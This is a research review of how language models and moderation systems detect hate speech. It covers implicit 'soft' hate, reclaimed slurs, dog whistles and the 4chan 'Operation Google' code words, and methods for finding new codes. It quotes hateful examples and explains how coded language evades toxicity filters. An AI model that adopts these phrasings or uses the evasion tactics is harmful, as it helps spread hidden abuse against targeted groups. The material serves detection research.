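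By 2026 the average score on HateCheck had little left to reveal. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current language models from Chinese companies and found balanced accuracies of 95.3 to 96.6 percent. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on hateful cases and the accuracy on harmless ones.)

The remaining errors were less evenly spread across groups. One of the models, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. For example, Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but labelled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. When Wang and Song added a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic, neither gap shrank by a statistically significant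 amount. The definition did not list immigrants, and adding it made Hy4 miss more of the hate against them.

Most of the toxic sentences about women that Hy4 missed contained no profanity, though four did. When a sentence names a group but contains no slur, the result depends on whether the system classifies it as an attack on the group or on one person. These models evidently do not apply the same test to every group.

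ToxiGen, which Hartvigsen and colleagues published in 2022, is a set of 274,000 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups, focused on hostility without slurs or profanity. Researchers have used it to test detectors and used its prompts to see what language models write. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, applied a method for reducing toxic output to GPT-2, an old OpenAI model. The share of safe outputs was 100 percent with ordinary prompts and 98.5 percent with ToxiGen's. They interpret the difference as a weakness in handling implicit hate, but they judged safety using Perspective, which misses a lot of implicit hate, so the true share with ToxiGen's prompts could be well below 98.5 percent.

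### SoftHateBench

SoftHateBench compares openly hateful posts with reasonable-sounding arguments that Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz intended to support the same conclusions. It has 4,745 items about 28 target groups, each in four versions, for a total of 18,980 texts.

The hard version is a real post from an older dataset. In one item, the writer says they "would have torched" a Muslim woman's headscarf. The base version is an argument in neutral language, in this item that public institutions often ban clothing that promotes a religious ideology and that several have rejected Muslim women's headscarves. The third version replaces the name of the group with a vaguer phrase, here "women of that faith". The last version is a casual post whose writer claims to have nothing against anyone's beliefs, then wonders whether there is a reason that secular societies keep banning "certain religious garments".

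Su and colleagues tested twelve systems on all four versions. Three were encoders, which are older classifiers such as HateBERT that learn from labelled hate speech. Six were general language models, and three were safety models, which are language models trained for moderation. The table gives the average percentage of texts each type flagged as hateful.

| Systems | Hard | Base argument | Vague about the group | Vague about the hostility |
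|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoders (3) | 57.3 | 16.8 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 | 87.3 | 53.1 | 33.9 | 37.2 |
| Smaller open language models (4) | 91.1 | 65.0 | 45.0 | 26.5 |
| Safety models (3) | 70.4 | 35.1 | 37.7 | 17.8 |
| All twelve | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |

The encoders did worst on the arguments, and one flagged almost none. Training for moderation did not reliably help. LlamaGuard3-1B, a safety model from Meta, flagged 71.2 percent of the hard posts but only 0.6 percent of the vaguest versions. GPT-5-mini did best on the vaguest versions, flagging 49.8 percent. Qwen3Guard-4B was an exception, flagging a larger share of the texts that were vague about the group (70.8 percent) than of the hard posts (57.9 percent).

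These figures probably overstate the difference between hard and soft hate. Su and colleagues kept a hard post only if at least eight of eleven detectors flagged it, and several of those detectors were also among the twelve systems tested, so the high scores on hard posts partly result from this selection. The arguments had to get past two other hate detectors, which probably made them harder to detect than arguments that people post online.

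The main test also includes no harmless texts, so a system that flagged everything would score 100 percent. Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, flagged 73.5 percent of the base arguments, more than any other system. It may be unusually good at detecting soft hate, or it may tend to flag any argument about a minority.

To address this problem, Su and colleagues made harmless counterparts to some of the arguments, such as a case for welcoming a group instead of restricting it. They then compared three models on these pairs and two older benchmarks.

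| Model | HateCheck | Latent Hatred | SoftHateBench with harmless counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.1% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.6% | 76.3% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS | 92.8% | 76.6% | 55.1% |

These accuracies are a better guide to current performance than the detection rates because they also count false alarms. All three models were over 90 percent accurate on HateCheck, but GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, scored only slightly above the 50 percent expected from guessing on the SoftHateBench pairs. Human annotators agreed with the intended labels on 85.7 percent of a similar balanced sample. The task is therefore difficult for people too, but GPT-5-mini was still about 13 points behind them. More capable models released since these tests may have closed some of this gap.

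Some of the misses may also be defensible. GPT-5-mini flagged 84.7 percent of the base arguments against gay and lesbian people but only 20 percent of those against elites. A moderator whose policy covers only protected groups would allow most attacks on elites too.

### An argument with an unstated conclusion

Soft hate is hard to detect because the hostile part of the argument is missing from the text. Su and colleagues break such arguments into five steps, and a reader sees only two of them.

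| Step | Example | Does the text state it? |
|---|---|---|
| A widely shared belief | "Groups that increase crime harm the community." | Yes |
| A claim about a particular group | This group increases crime in our town. | Yes |
| An intermediate conclusion | This group harms our community. | No |
| A general rule | Whatever causes harm should be controlled. | No |
| The hostile conclusion | This group should be expelled. | No |

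The shared belief is almost a truism, and the claim about the group sounds like one that crime statistics could confirm or refute. A reader who accepts both will probably accept the intermediate conclusion, and the rule is so familiar that many people will apply it without noticing. The last step is weaker than it looks, because a town can control crime without expelling anyone. But the writer never has to defend that step and can deny having meant it.

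To find out where models go wrong, Su and colleagues gave three small language models some of the missing reasoning steps. With only the visible text, Qwen3-4B flagged 23.0 percent of the vaguest posts. It flagged 92.4 percent when the prompt also stated the intermediate conclusion, and 94.2 percent when the prompt stated the rule as well. They conclude that the models can recognise hate but often fail to make the inference needed to see it.

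This conclusion is plausible, but the experiment supports it less well than it appears to. "This group harms our community" is already a hostile statement, so adding it to the prompt gives the model something explicit to flag. The experiment also included no harmless arguments, so it cannot show whether Qwen would flag any text with an accusation attached. The results do make one alternative explanation unlikely, namely that the model detects the hostile conclusion but classifies it as acceptable.

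### What machine-written test items can show

Researchers can use machine-written texts to vary one feature of a message at a time. They can also generate thousands of examples of content that is rare in existing datasets, such as dehumanising metaphors, which made up 1.9 percent of the posts that Wiegand and colleagues classified. These texts do not show how common such messages are on a real platform, so a detection rate of 21 percent on SoftHateBench's vaguest posts does not mean that platforms miss 79 percent of the hate they receive.

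Researchers also have to check that the texts are labeled correctly. When three trained annotators examined 500 SoftHateBench items, a majority accepted 85 percent of the base arguments as soft hate, 76 percent of the texts that were vague about the group, and only 64 percent of the vaguest posts. The headscarf example shows why some items were rejected. Its base version is close to a factual report about existing laws, and someone who opposes those laws could write the same sentences. A system that agreed perfectly with these annotators would flag about 64 percent of the vaguest posts, so the systems' 21.2 percent average is more fairly compared with 64 percent than with 100 percent. Weaker examples therefore explain some of the decline in detection from one version to the next, although the detection rate fell much faster than the annotators' acceptance rate.

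The texts at least resemble real posts. Su and colleagues mixed 155 of them with 155 real soft-hate posts from X, and annotators could tell which were which only 57.1 percent of the time.

Detectors may perform differently on machine-written text and real posts even when the two are similar in style. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* compared detectors on hate speech from several language models and from people. Perspective's F1 was 0.93 on text from GPT-3.5, 0.61 on text from GPT-4 and 0.48 on human-written text. TweetHate, the best detector overall, scored 0.91, 0.75 and 0.66 on the same three sources. The human-written texts came from a separate dataset with its own labels, so differences in definition may account for part of the drop. Still, the scores clearly depend on who or what wrote the text, and a good result on machine-written hate speech may not carry over to forum posts.

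### White supremacists who seldom swear

*Very Fine People*, a 2022 report by the information scientist Libby Hemphill for the Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, gives some evidence about real forums. Hemphill's team collected 274,668 posts from Stormfront, a white nationalist forum, and 755,807 tweets from accounts in a network of the "alt-right", a far-right movement. They compared these with 509,982 comments from popular Reddit pages.

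The white supremacists in Hemphill's study used less profanity than ordinary Reddit users. On Stormfront, "white" or "whites" appeared in 19 percent of posts, while several common slurs for Black people and Jews appeared in only a handful. Users talked about white decline and Jewish power in fairly polite language. According to Hemphill, this makes them look respectable and helps them avoid detectors that rely on offensive words. A detector that treats profanity as a sign of toxicity would tend to rate a typical Reddit argument about a video game as more toxic than a Stormfront post claiming that Jews are a threat.

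The comparison may make the alt-right look more polite than it was, because the team could not collect posts that users or platforms had already deleted, and Twitter's moderators had probably removed the crudest ones. This bias matters less for judging what moderation misses, since the surviving posts are the ones it missed.

Hemphill recommends that platforms give less weight to profanity and more to other habits of white supremacist writing, such as plural nouns for groups ("Jews", "whites") and adding "white" to other words. This would catch more polite hostility, but it could also wrongly flag posts by Jews about themselves, so a new list of words alone might lead to different false alarms.

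### Reclaimed slurs

Word-based moderation also flags people who use offensive words without hostility. Members of a group may reclaim a slur by using it among themselves as a sign of pride or friendship. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), an audit from November, tested whether language models can distinguish reclaimed slurs from abuse.

The audit used 300 English posts, 100 each for the n-word, a homophobic slur and the b-word. At least five members of the targeted community had labelled each post. Chance and Chang tested four general language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and four moderation systems, including OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, with Perspective for comparison. Where possible, they asked each system whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory. For systems that can only give a score or a warning, they counted a high score or a warning as "derogatory".

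No system agreed well with the annotators. Across the three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. About 59 percent of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have given an accuracy of 0.59. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only when the prompt defined reclaimed and derogatory use. WildGuard, a moderation system from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use, though its developers designed it mainly to check conversations with chatbots.

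The results were best for the b-word and worst for the n-word, on which almost every system had a negative kappa. Chance and Chang note that reclaimed use of the b-word is widespread among dominant groups, while reclaimed use of the n-word belongs to Black communities. They cannot determine the cause from their data, but whatever it is, moderation by these systems would silence Black users most often.

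LlamaGuard 3 applies a policy that defines hate by its message, as content that demeans or dehumanises people because of characteristics such as race. A friendly use of a reclaimed slur does neither, yet the system flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the homophobic slur at high rates, much as one would expect from a rule about words.

The comparison makes the systems look somewhat worse than they are, because the annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group in question, while the basic prompt did not give the models this assumption. The same post can be affectionate from one writer and abusive from another, so the two sets of judgments are only partly comparable. A second prompt included the assumption, along with definitions. It improved the results for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Google's Gemma 2 but worsened them for Llama 3 and WildChat, so the missing information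 explains only part of the disagreement.

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, 2026), which introduced the 300 posts, found that group members may also interpret a post differently from one another when it gives no clear sign of who wrote it or why. A platform cannot fix this by asking one member of each community to decide.

HateCheck also tests reclaimed slurs. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that Llama 3 got 71 percent of these cases wrong and that Flan-T5, an older Google model, got 48 percent wrong. In Wang and Song's newer tests, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of the harmless statements about Black people, but at most 3.6 percent of those about any other group. Eight of the 13 wrongly flagged statements about Black people contained reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. Most of the gap disappeared when Wang and Song compared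 sentences that differed only in the group named. The model seems to have reacted more to the slurs than to the mention of Black people.

### Quotations, dialect and the names of groups

People who object to hate speech often quote it. Wiegand and colleagues looked at 50 tweets containing the words "homosexuality is unnatural" and found that in 76 percent of them, the writer was reporting the claim and clearly opposed it. A filter that flagged this phrase would mostly flag tweets by people who reject the claim.

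Language models have made the same mistake. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, three older models wrongly flagged 77 to 94 percent of the HateCheck examples in which people quoted hate speech to criticise it. The newer models seem much better at this. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, which Wang and Song single out for this kind of error, got 27 of 173 such cases wrong, or 16 percent. In some explanations, it identified the quotation but still treated the derogatory phrase as objectionable.

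African American English is a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, and moderation systems flag it too often, according to several studies that Wang and Song cite, including 2019 work by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber. Chance and Chang attribute this to systems relying on the presence of a term instead of its context. Annotators can also introduce the bias. Sap and colleagues found that more conservative annotators were more likely to rate posts in this dialect as toxic, and a classifier trained on such labels can copy the error. Reclaimed slurs make the problem worse, because a word that is ordinary in one community may be on another's list of offensive terms.

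Moderation systems can wrongly flag a post just because it names a group. *Lost in Moderation* sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that they often treated identity terms such as "black" as evidence of hate. A classifier could learn this shortcut from SBFrames, where most posts that mention a minority are abusive. The services wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs, criticism of hate speech, and content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also missed implicit hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, so some of the same groups were affected by both kinds of error.

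### Errors in both directions

Both kinds of error come from treating offensive words as a substitute for hostile messages. Suppose the invented forum also has 900 harmless posts, and 50 of them contain an offensive word because the writer is swearing at a printer, greeting a friend with a reclaimed slur or quoting an insult to condemn it. A filter that flags every post with an offensive word will flag 110 posts, 60 of them hostile. Its precision is about 55 percent and its recall is 60 percent. Even with a perfect word list, it makes 90 mistakes by flagging 50 harmless posts and missing 40 hostile ones.

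Changing the list of words would not help much. Adding words would make the filter flag more harmless posts, and it would still miss polite hostility. Removing slurs would stop it from flagging some friendly uses but also let through abuse that contains the same words.

Systems that score posts can also mistake reclaimed language for abuse and miss derogatory uses. In the audit by Chance and Chang, Omni-Moderation often gave high hate or harassment scores to posts that community members considered reclaimed uses, while many derogatory posts with the b-word got a hate score near zero. No threshold can separate the two groups if reclaimed uses score higher than derogatory ones. When the researchers told ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, that reclaimed language did not violate its policy, its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The model flagged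 fewer reclaimed uses but became more likely to miss derogatory ones.

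## Code words and dog whistles

Code words and dog whistles are ordinary expressions to which some people give a hostile meaning. They are the reverse of reclaimed slurs, which are offensive words used without hostility. The hostile meaning is a convention, so readers have to learn that "skypes" meant Jews, as they learn any other word. Sarcasm is different because readers can work it out from the situation. Anyone who knows a code word can put it on a list, which is impossible with sarcasm, but its users can also switch to a new one.

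A code word replaces a term that moderators would act on, and its message is meant only for insiders. Magu and Luo (2018) point out in *Determining Code Words in Euphemistic Hate Speech Using Word Embedding Networks* that posts with code words are often direct attacks, and count as implicit only because of the substitution. A dog whistle also has a message for outsiders. For example, a politician who praises "family values" may want most voters to hear a pleasant platitude and religious conservatives to hear that the politician is on their side.

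Replacing a code word with the plain term, such as "skypes" with "Jews", leaves the post's meaning unchanged and makes it easier to detect. Doing the same to a dog whistle defeats its purpose, because outsiders can then understand the message the speaker was hiding from them. Researchers who build datasets often ignore this distinction. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) treats product-name codes as one type of dog whistle, so its figures cover both.

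### How a dog whistle reaches its audience

*Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language* (Saul, 2018) distinguishes overt dog whistles, which only part of the audience understands, from covert ones, which influence people who do not notice them. George W. Bush used an overt one in 2003 when he spoke of the "wonder-working power" in the goodness and faith of the American people. Most listeners heard an ordinary compliment, but fundamentalist Christians recognised a phrase they use for the power of Christ. The phrase was not hostile, so a dog whistle need not be toxic.

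Saul's main example of a covert dog whistle is a 1988 advertisement for George H. W. Bush's presidential campaign. It told the story of Willie Horton, a Black prisoner who had raped a woman and stabbed a man while on temporary release. The advertisement showed Horton's photograph but never mentioned race. Saul draws on data from the political scientist Tali Mendelberg, who found that racially resentful voters were more likely to favour Bush the more they saw of the advertisement. That link began to weaken as soon as Jesse Jackson publicly called the advertisement racist. Saul concludes that a covert dog whistle activates attitudes that people would not knowingly act on, and becomes much less effective once they notice it.

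The linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready explain dog whistles by what listeners recognise about the speaker. McCready writes in *Dogwhistles. Ideology and Trust* (2020) that an identifying dog whistle covertly signals that the speaker is a certain kind of person, while an enriching one also adds something to the message. Mendelsohn and colleagues illustrate the added message with the word "cosmopolitan". Most people take an attack on the "cosmopolitan elite" to be about worldly, well-travelled people, but listeners who recognise the speaker as an antisemite take it to be about Jews.

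The accounts differ on what the intended audience has to notice. For Henderson and McCready, listeners get the hidden meaning by recognising who is speaking. *Dog Whistles, Covertly Coded Speech, and the Practices that Enable Them* summarises Saul's view that a covert dog whistle succeeds only if the audience is unaware of the speaker's intention. The Horton data support Saul in that case, since the advertisement became less effective when people saw its purpose. A defender of Henderson and McCready could reply that people can recognise a kindred spirit without being able to say how. Saul's account is also less certain than it was because, according to a footnote, it is no longer clear after Donald Trump's rise that a racist dog whistle would fail if its audience recognised it.

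The disagreement affects who can label a benchmark. An insider, or a researcher who has studied the insiders, can explain what an overt dog whistle means. If Saul is right, even the people influenced by a covert dog whistle cannot report its meaning. Researchers can detect its effect only by experiment. In 2005, Hurwitz and Peffley asked two groups the same question about prison spending, but included the phrase "inner city" for only one group. An annotator could not run such an experiment for a single post, so benchmarks can realistically cover only expressions whose hidden meaning somebody knows.

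### The life of a code word

The code word "Skypes" comes from a campaign called Operation Google. In late 2016 Google announced tools for moderating toxic comments automatically, and users of the anonymous forum 4chan retaliated by referring to the groups they attacked with product names and other harmless words, so that the tools would not recognise the posts.

The code soon spread to Twitter, where users often put several code words into one tweet. Magu and Luo suggest that these users were trying to establish the code among their followers, who might have taken a single odd word for a mistake. The users may also have hated several groups. If followers did have to learn the code from tweets, anyone else who read enough of them could learn it too, so the code would have been hard to keep secret.

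Within months, *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media* (2017) exposed the code words by printing a table of them with their meanings. It also described software for separating hateful tweets about "skypes" from tweets about video calls. Magu and Luo listed eleven code words the following year. By 2023, Mendelsohn and colleagues were using Operation Google as a standard example in the taxonomy for their public glossary.

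In seven years the word had gone from a brand name to a documented slur. Whether that makes a sentence containing it explicitly toxic depends on the definition. The sentence becomes explicit under Jin and colleagues' vocabulary test once people count "skypes" as an offensive word, and under Waseem and colleagues' test to readers who have learned the meaning. Only ElSherief and colleagues' test, which is based on whether the language is coded, classifies the sentence the same way throughout.

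A benchmark's labels stay fixed while language changes. Suppose that annotators in October 2016 did not know the code and labelled a hateful tweet about "skypes" harmless. A system that later learned the code would lose precision on that benchmark for correctly flagging the tweet. A benchmark full of 2016 codes would instead reward systems for detecting words that people may have stopped using, and would not measure how they handle new ones. TextDetox would exclude such a tweet in any year. Before the code was exposed, the tweet contained no listed word to delete, and afterwards a system could delete the word but the attack would remain.

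Code words can also change meaning after they are recorded. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) took definitions from the 2023 glossary, which lists "terrorist" as a dog whistle against Muslims. In many of the Reddit comments they found, the word was aimed at liberals instead. The members of Congress who mentioned Willie Horton in 1988 were very conservative, but those who mentioned him soon afterwards were more liberal on average, presumably because they were criticising the advertisement. A detector that still treated his name as a racist signal would flag these critics.

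People who maintain lists know about this problem. The annotation guide for *FASCIST-O-METER* (2025), a classifier for neo-fascist language, describes its list of terms as incomplete because internet culture keeps changing, and refers annotators to two watchdog organisations' websites to look up unfamiliar words. Mendelsohn and colleagues invite the public to add to their glossary, which is still in use. *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?* (2026), for example, took its dog whistles from that glossary. But a term can enter a glossary only after somebody outside the group that uses it has noticed the term.

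### Finding code words that nobody has listed

Software can help people notice code words, because a word with a hidden meaning appears in unusual contexts. Magu and Luo used a four-step method to look for words that seem out of place in hateful tweets. The method relied on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to words so that words from similar contexts get similar numbers.

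1. They picked out 850 tweets that used "skypes" hatefully and assumed that they knew no other code word.
2. They kept only the nouns, since a code word stands for the name of a group. They removed nouns that were already negative, very general or very specific, and those with an obvious connection to antisemitism.
3. Using embeddings trained on news articles, they measured how far apart each pair of remaining words is in ordinary writing. Harmless brand names should be far from the usual vocabulary of hate.
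4. They linked words that occurred in the same tweet, recorded the distance on each link, and ranked the words by eigenvector centrality, a measure that is high for words linked to other high-ranking words.

The method ranked four code words in the first four places, while a simple ranking by frequency had put them at 10th, 23rd, 67th and 232nd. It ranked another code word only 215th, and it could not rank three others because they were missing from the news embeddings.

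This was an easy test in some ways. Every tweet in the sample was hateful, and the code words had been invented together and often appeared together, which raised their ranking. A new code word that spread on its own might not rank as high. The method also needs one known code word to start from. *Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media* (2017) adds that researchers need to know how people use a word in general English, not only in hateful communities.

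Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, took almost the opposite approach and looked for ordinary words that fit where a forbidden term would go. They started with a list of such terms, for example the names of drugs, and collected sentences containing them from online forums. They hid the drug's name in each sentence and had the language model BERT guess the missing word. "This 22 year old former ___ addict" strongly suggests a drug, whereas "Why is it so hard to find ___?" could be about anything. They discarded a sentence if none of BERT's top five guesses was on the list. They then scored every word c in BERT's vocabulary by adding up how probable it was in each remaining sentence m:

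score(c) = Σ P(c | m)

Ordinary words with high scores are candidate code words because they appear where people talk about drugs. Reference lists of slang included 45 percent of the top 20 candidates for drugs and weapons, and 40 percent for sexual terms. Some candidates counted as errors were real drug slang missing from the lists, so the method found new terms.

The method did much worse on hate speech than on drug slang. In a preliminary experiment with racial slurs, it produced many false matches, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the way people use slurs. "Pot" refers to one particular drug, but the writers in their data used slurs loosely and interchangeably with general swear words, so the surrounding sentence did not show which group, if any, they meant. Success with drug slang is therefore weak evidence that software can keep a list of hateful code words up to date.

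Both methods produce only candidate words, which people then have to check. In *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremists' private vocabulary, experts saw each word with examples of its use before deciding whether it belonged to the group's language.

### What language models know about dog whistles

A language model may have learned code words from its training text without being given a list. Mendelsohn and colleagues tested this with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Their glossary has 340 expressions, mostly from the United States, collected from research, news coverage, blogs and wikis. They tested 480 forms of these expressions with 12 prompts each, and one team member checked all 5,760 answers by hand. The table gives the share of answers that contained the hidden meaning.

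| | Prompt asks what the term means | Prompt asks what it secretly means |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of a dog whistle | 8.5% | 29.6% |
| With a definition | 43.7% | 54.3% |

GPT-3 had evidently learned many of the hidden meanings but seldom gave them unless the prompt hinted that one existed. It gave the hidden meaning of about 80 percent of the expressions in response to at least one prompt. Moderation is harder than this test because the system isn't told which word in a post may be coded.

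When the team asked GPT-3 for examples of dog whistles, it produced 69 percent of the glossary's entries from formal politics and 13 percent of those from the internet. One explanation they consider is that the model had memorised articles exposing particular dog whistles, which would favour expressions journalists already knew.

They also filled 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck with the ordinary name of a group, a slur or a dog whistle. On average, Perspective gave the versions with dog whistles much lower toxicity scores than the others. Surprisingly, it also scored slurs lower than ordinary group names, especially antisemitic slurs, perhaps because it did not recognise them and so missed them as it would a code word.

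Kruk and colleagues tested whether models could recognise dog whistles in actual sentences. They used 100 sentences, half of which contained one, and compared four models with 62 crowd workers. The table gives accuracy for the crowd workers and two of the models.

| Task | Crowd workers | GPT-4, no examples | Gemini, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether there is a dog whistle | 66.8% | 85.0% | 86.7% |
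| Identify it | 49.0% | 59.8% | 75.5% |
| Define it | 47.3% | 54.6% | 73.5% |

The models often detected that something was wrong but could not identify what, and sometimes singled out a provocative word that was not coded. They outperformed the crowd workers, but these workers were members of the general public, and people who study extremism would probably have done better.

GPT-4 was much more reliable when Kruk and colleagues gave it a word's hidden meaning and had it pick which of ten sentences used the word that way. They used this method to build the Silent Signals dataset. They first searched 45 controversial Reddit forums and speeches to the US Congress for glossary terms, which returned about 7.1 million passages. They then sampled 100,000 passages, ran GPT-4 on each three times, and kept the 16,550 that it labeled as coded every time. This made the dataset more precise but left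 out some coded uses.

In a manual check of 400 passages, 85.3 percent used the term in the glossary's sense, or 89.4 percent counting apparently new coded meanings. In most of the remaining errors, the speaker referred to a prejudice without endorsing it, as when a congresswoman warned in 2001 that Muslims feared a war against Islam. Detectors similarly misclassify posts that quote hate speech to condemn it.

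More recent work still finds that models need to be told what to look for. Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, tested GPT-4o and a small Llama model on reports of antisemitic incidents. In one example, GPT-4o did not recognise an incident as antisemitic until the prompt defined the relevant types of harm. Definitions helped most with incidents that involved rhetoric, such as old antisemitic tropes, and the team concludes that the models' understanding of antisemitic symbols and history is still limited. The study used descriptions of events rather than posts, and the best models of late 2026 are well ahead of both models tested and may do much better. But even an excellent model can't have learned a code that users invented after its training text was collected.

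### Most uses of a coded word are innocent

Even with a complete list of code words, a moderation system still has to distinguish coded uses from ordinary ones. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that most terms in their glossary also have harmless meanings, which may be more common than the hidden ones. The glossary includes "bankers" because antisemites use it to mean Jews, but nearly everyone who writes about bankers means people who work in banks.

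Suppose 100,000 posts contain such a word, and a fairly good detector catches 90 percent of the coded uses and wrongly flags 5 percent of the innocent ones. Its precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of these posts in which the word is coded.

| Share of uses that are coded | Coded posts flagged | Innocent posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |
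| 16.55% | 14,895 | 4,173 | 78% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |

A benchmark with equal numbers of coded and innocent uses would report a precision of 95 percent. If one use in a hundred is coded, the same detector is wrong about more than five of every six posts it flags. In general, if b is the base rate, r the detector's recall and f the share of innocent uses it flags, then

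precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

If 1 percent of the posts containing a listed term use it as code, the detector could flag no more than about 0.9 percent of the innocent posts for half of its flags to be correct. A plain word list flags every post containing the term, so its precision would be 1 percent.

The second row uses the proportion that GPT-4 consistently labeled as coded in the Silent Signals sample. GPT-4 made errors in both directions, so the true share could be higher or lower. The sample is also a poor guide to a general platform, because the Reddit comments came from forums chosen for being controversial. A word like "bankers" is probably coded far less often on an ordinary news site. The same detector could therefore be useful on an extremist forum and nearly useless elsewhere. A platform would do better to treat a coded word as a reason to look at the surrounding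 posts than as a reason to delete.

Some wrongly flagged posts would come from the people the detector should protect. "Goy" is a Yiddish word for someone who is not Jewish, and antisemites have adopted it as a signal to one another. A filter for that signal would also catch Jews who use the word. Mendelsohn and colleagues raise another problem, which better precision would not solve. Software that uncovers hidden meanings could also expose people who use coded language to escape censorship under authoritarian governments, and some marginalised groups who use it for safety.

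## How euphemism changes the judgement of what it describes

Moderation researchers use the word "euphemism" in two senses. Zhu and colleagues use it for code words, which they describe as "ordinary-sounding words with a secret meaning". *CATs are Fuzzy PETs* (Gavidia, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses the more familiar sense of a mild or indirect expression that replaces an unpleasant one, such as "passed away" for "died". Outsiders aren't meant to understand a code word, whereas most people know what "passed away" means.

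A word can hide a meaning without softening it. Zhu and colleagues list "hooker" among the euphemisms for prostitution, although it is ruder than the term it replaces. *Recognizing Euphemisms and Dysphemisms Using Sentiment Analysis* (Felt and Riloff, 2020) would call it a dysphemism, a harsh expression for a sensitive subject, like "croaked" for "died".

Researchers still conflate two senses of "euphemism", mild wording and code words. Biyik, Barak and colleagues (2026), in *When Semantic Overlap Is Not Enough*, describe euphemisms as expressions that soften a harsh term and keep its meaning. They then say that detecting euphemisms is useful because people use them to obscure content that breaks a platform's rules. But a program that has learned to recognise "let go" as a mild way of saying "fired" will not necessarily find code words. Gavidia and colleagues similarly argue that Zhu's system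 detects forbidden topics and not necessarily euphemisms.

A glossary can reveal what a code word means, but most readers don't need one to understand that a phrase like "We should help those families return home" means expelling them. The phrase is dangerous only if people who understand it judge the expulsion less harshly than if the writer had used the word "expulsion".

### Bandura's theory of moral disengagement

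The psychologist Albert Bandura proposed an explanation of why euphemisms might change people's judgement. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), he argues that most people have moral standards and usually hold back from cruelty because they expect to feel guilty if they break them. But standards restrain people only when people apply them to their own actions, and people can avoid doing so in many ways, which Bandura calls moral disengagement.

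*Situationally Selective Activation of Moral Disengagement Mechanisms in School Bullying* (Thornberg, Daremark and colleagues, 2020) lists eight mechanisms from the theory. Bandura groups them by what the person reinterprets. The last column gives invented examples from someone helping to expel a group of families.

| What the person reinterprets | Mechanisms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Moral justification, euphemistic labelling, comparison with something worse | "We are helping them return home." |
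| Their own part in it | Shifting responsibility to an authority, spreading it across a group | "The council decided this." |
| The effects | Ignoring, minimising or misconstruing the harm | "They will soon settle in somewhere else." |
| The victims | Dehumanisation, blame | "They brought it on themselves." |

Euphemistic labelling gives a harmful act a more respectable name. Bandura's examples include "servicing the target" for bombing, "collateral damage" for the civilians the bombs kill, and "career alternative enhancement" for dismissal from a government job. Some people borrow the vocabulary of a legitimate activity, as when members of the Nixon administration called a criminal conspiracy a "game plan". Others use grammar that leaves out whoever did the harm. Euphemism is one of three mechanisms that reinterpret the act, and Bandura considers these the most powerful set because they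 can turn something shameful into a source of pride.

Bandura cites a 1975 experiment by Diener and colleagues as evidence that names affect behaviour. People in the experiment behaved much more cruelly when assaults had a sanitised name than when they were called aggression.

Thornberg and colleagues' findings suggest when people use euphemism. They asked 706 Swedish students aged 10 to 20 to imagine teasing a weaker classmate in four situations, then measured how far the students accepted each kind of excuse. When the classmate was likeable and kind, the students were least willing to dehumanise or blame the victim or to claim a moral purpose. They accepted euphemistic labelling more than most other excuses. The bullying was imagined, so the results may not show how the students would behave in a playground. But they fit the idea that a mild label is useful to people who have nothing against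 the victim. By the same reasoning, a reader who would reject "Those people are vermin" might accept "helping them return home".

Bandura's theory is mainly about people who excuse their own conduct. Most readers of a forum post are observers, who will never expel anyone and are only judging what somebody else proposes. Several newer experiments study such observers.

### Swapping one word in a description

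In *Controlling the narrative* (2021), Walker, Turpin and colleagues ran four studies with a total of 1,906 US residents. Participants read short statements about what someone had done, worded with either an agreeable or a disagreeable term. In an example from *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021), some participants read "Emily working at a meat processing plant" and others read "Emily working at a slaughterhouse". Other pairs of terms were "enhanced interrogation" and "torture", and "neutralizing" and "killing".

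In the first two studies, participants rated how much they agreed with the action, how true and how deceptive the statement was, and whether it was strictly speaking a lie. In the third, they judged the speaker's trustworthiness and moral character, and how much criticism the speaker deserved. In the fourth, some participants also received factual details of the event, and all participants rated only their agreement with the action.

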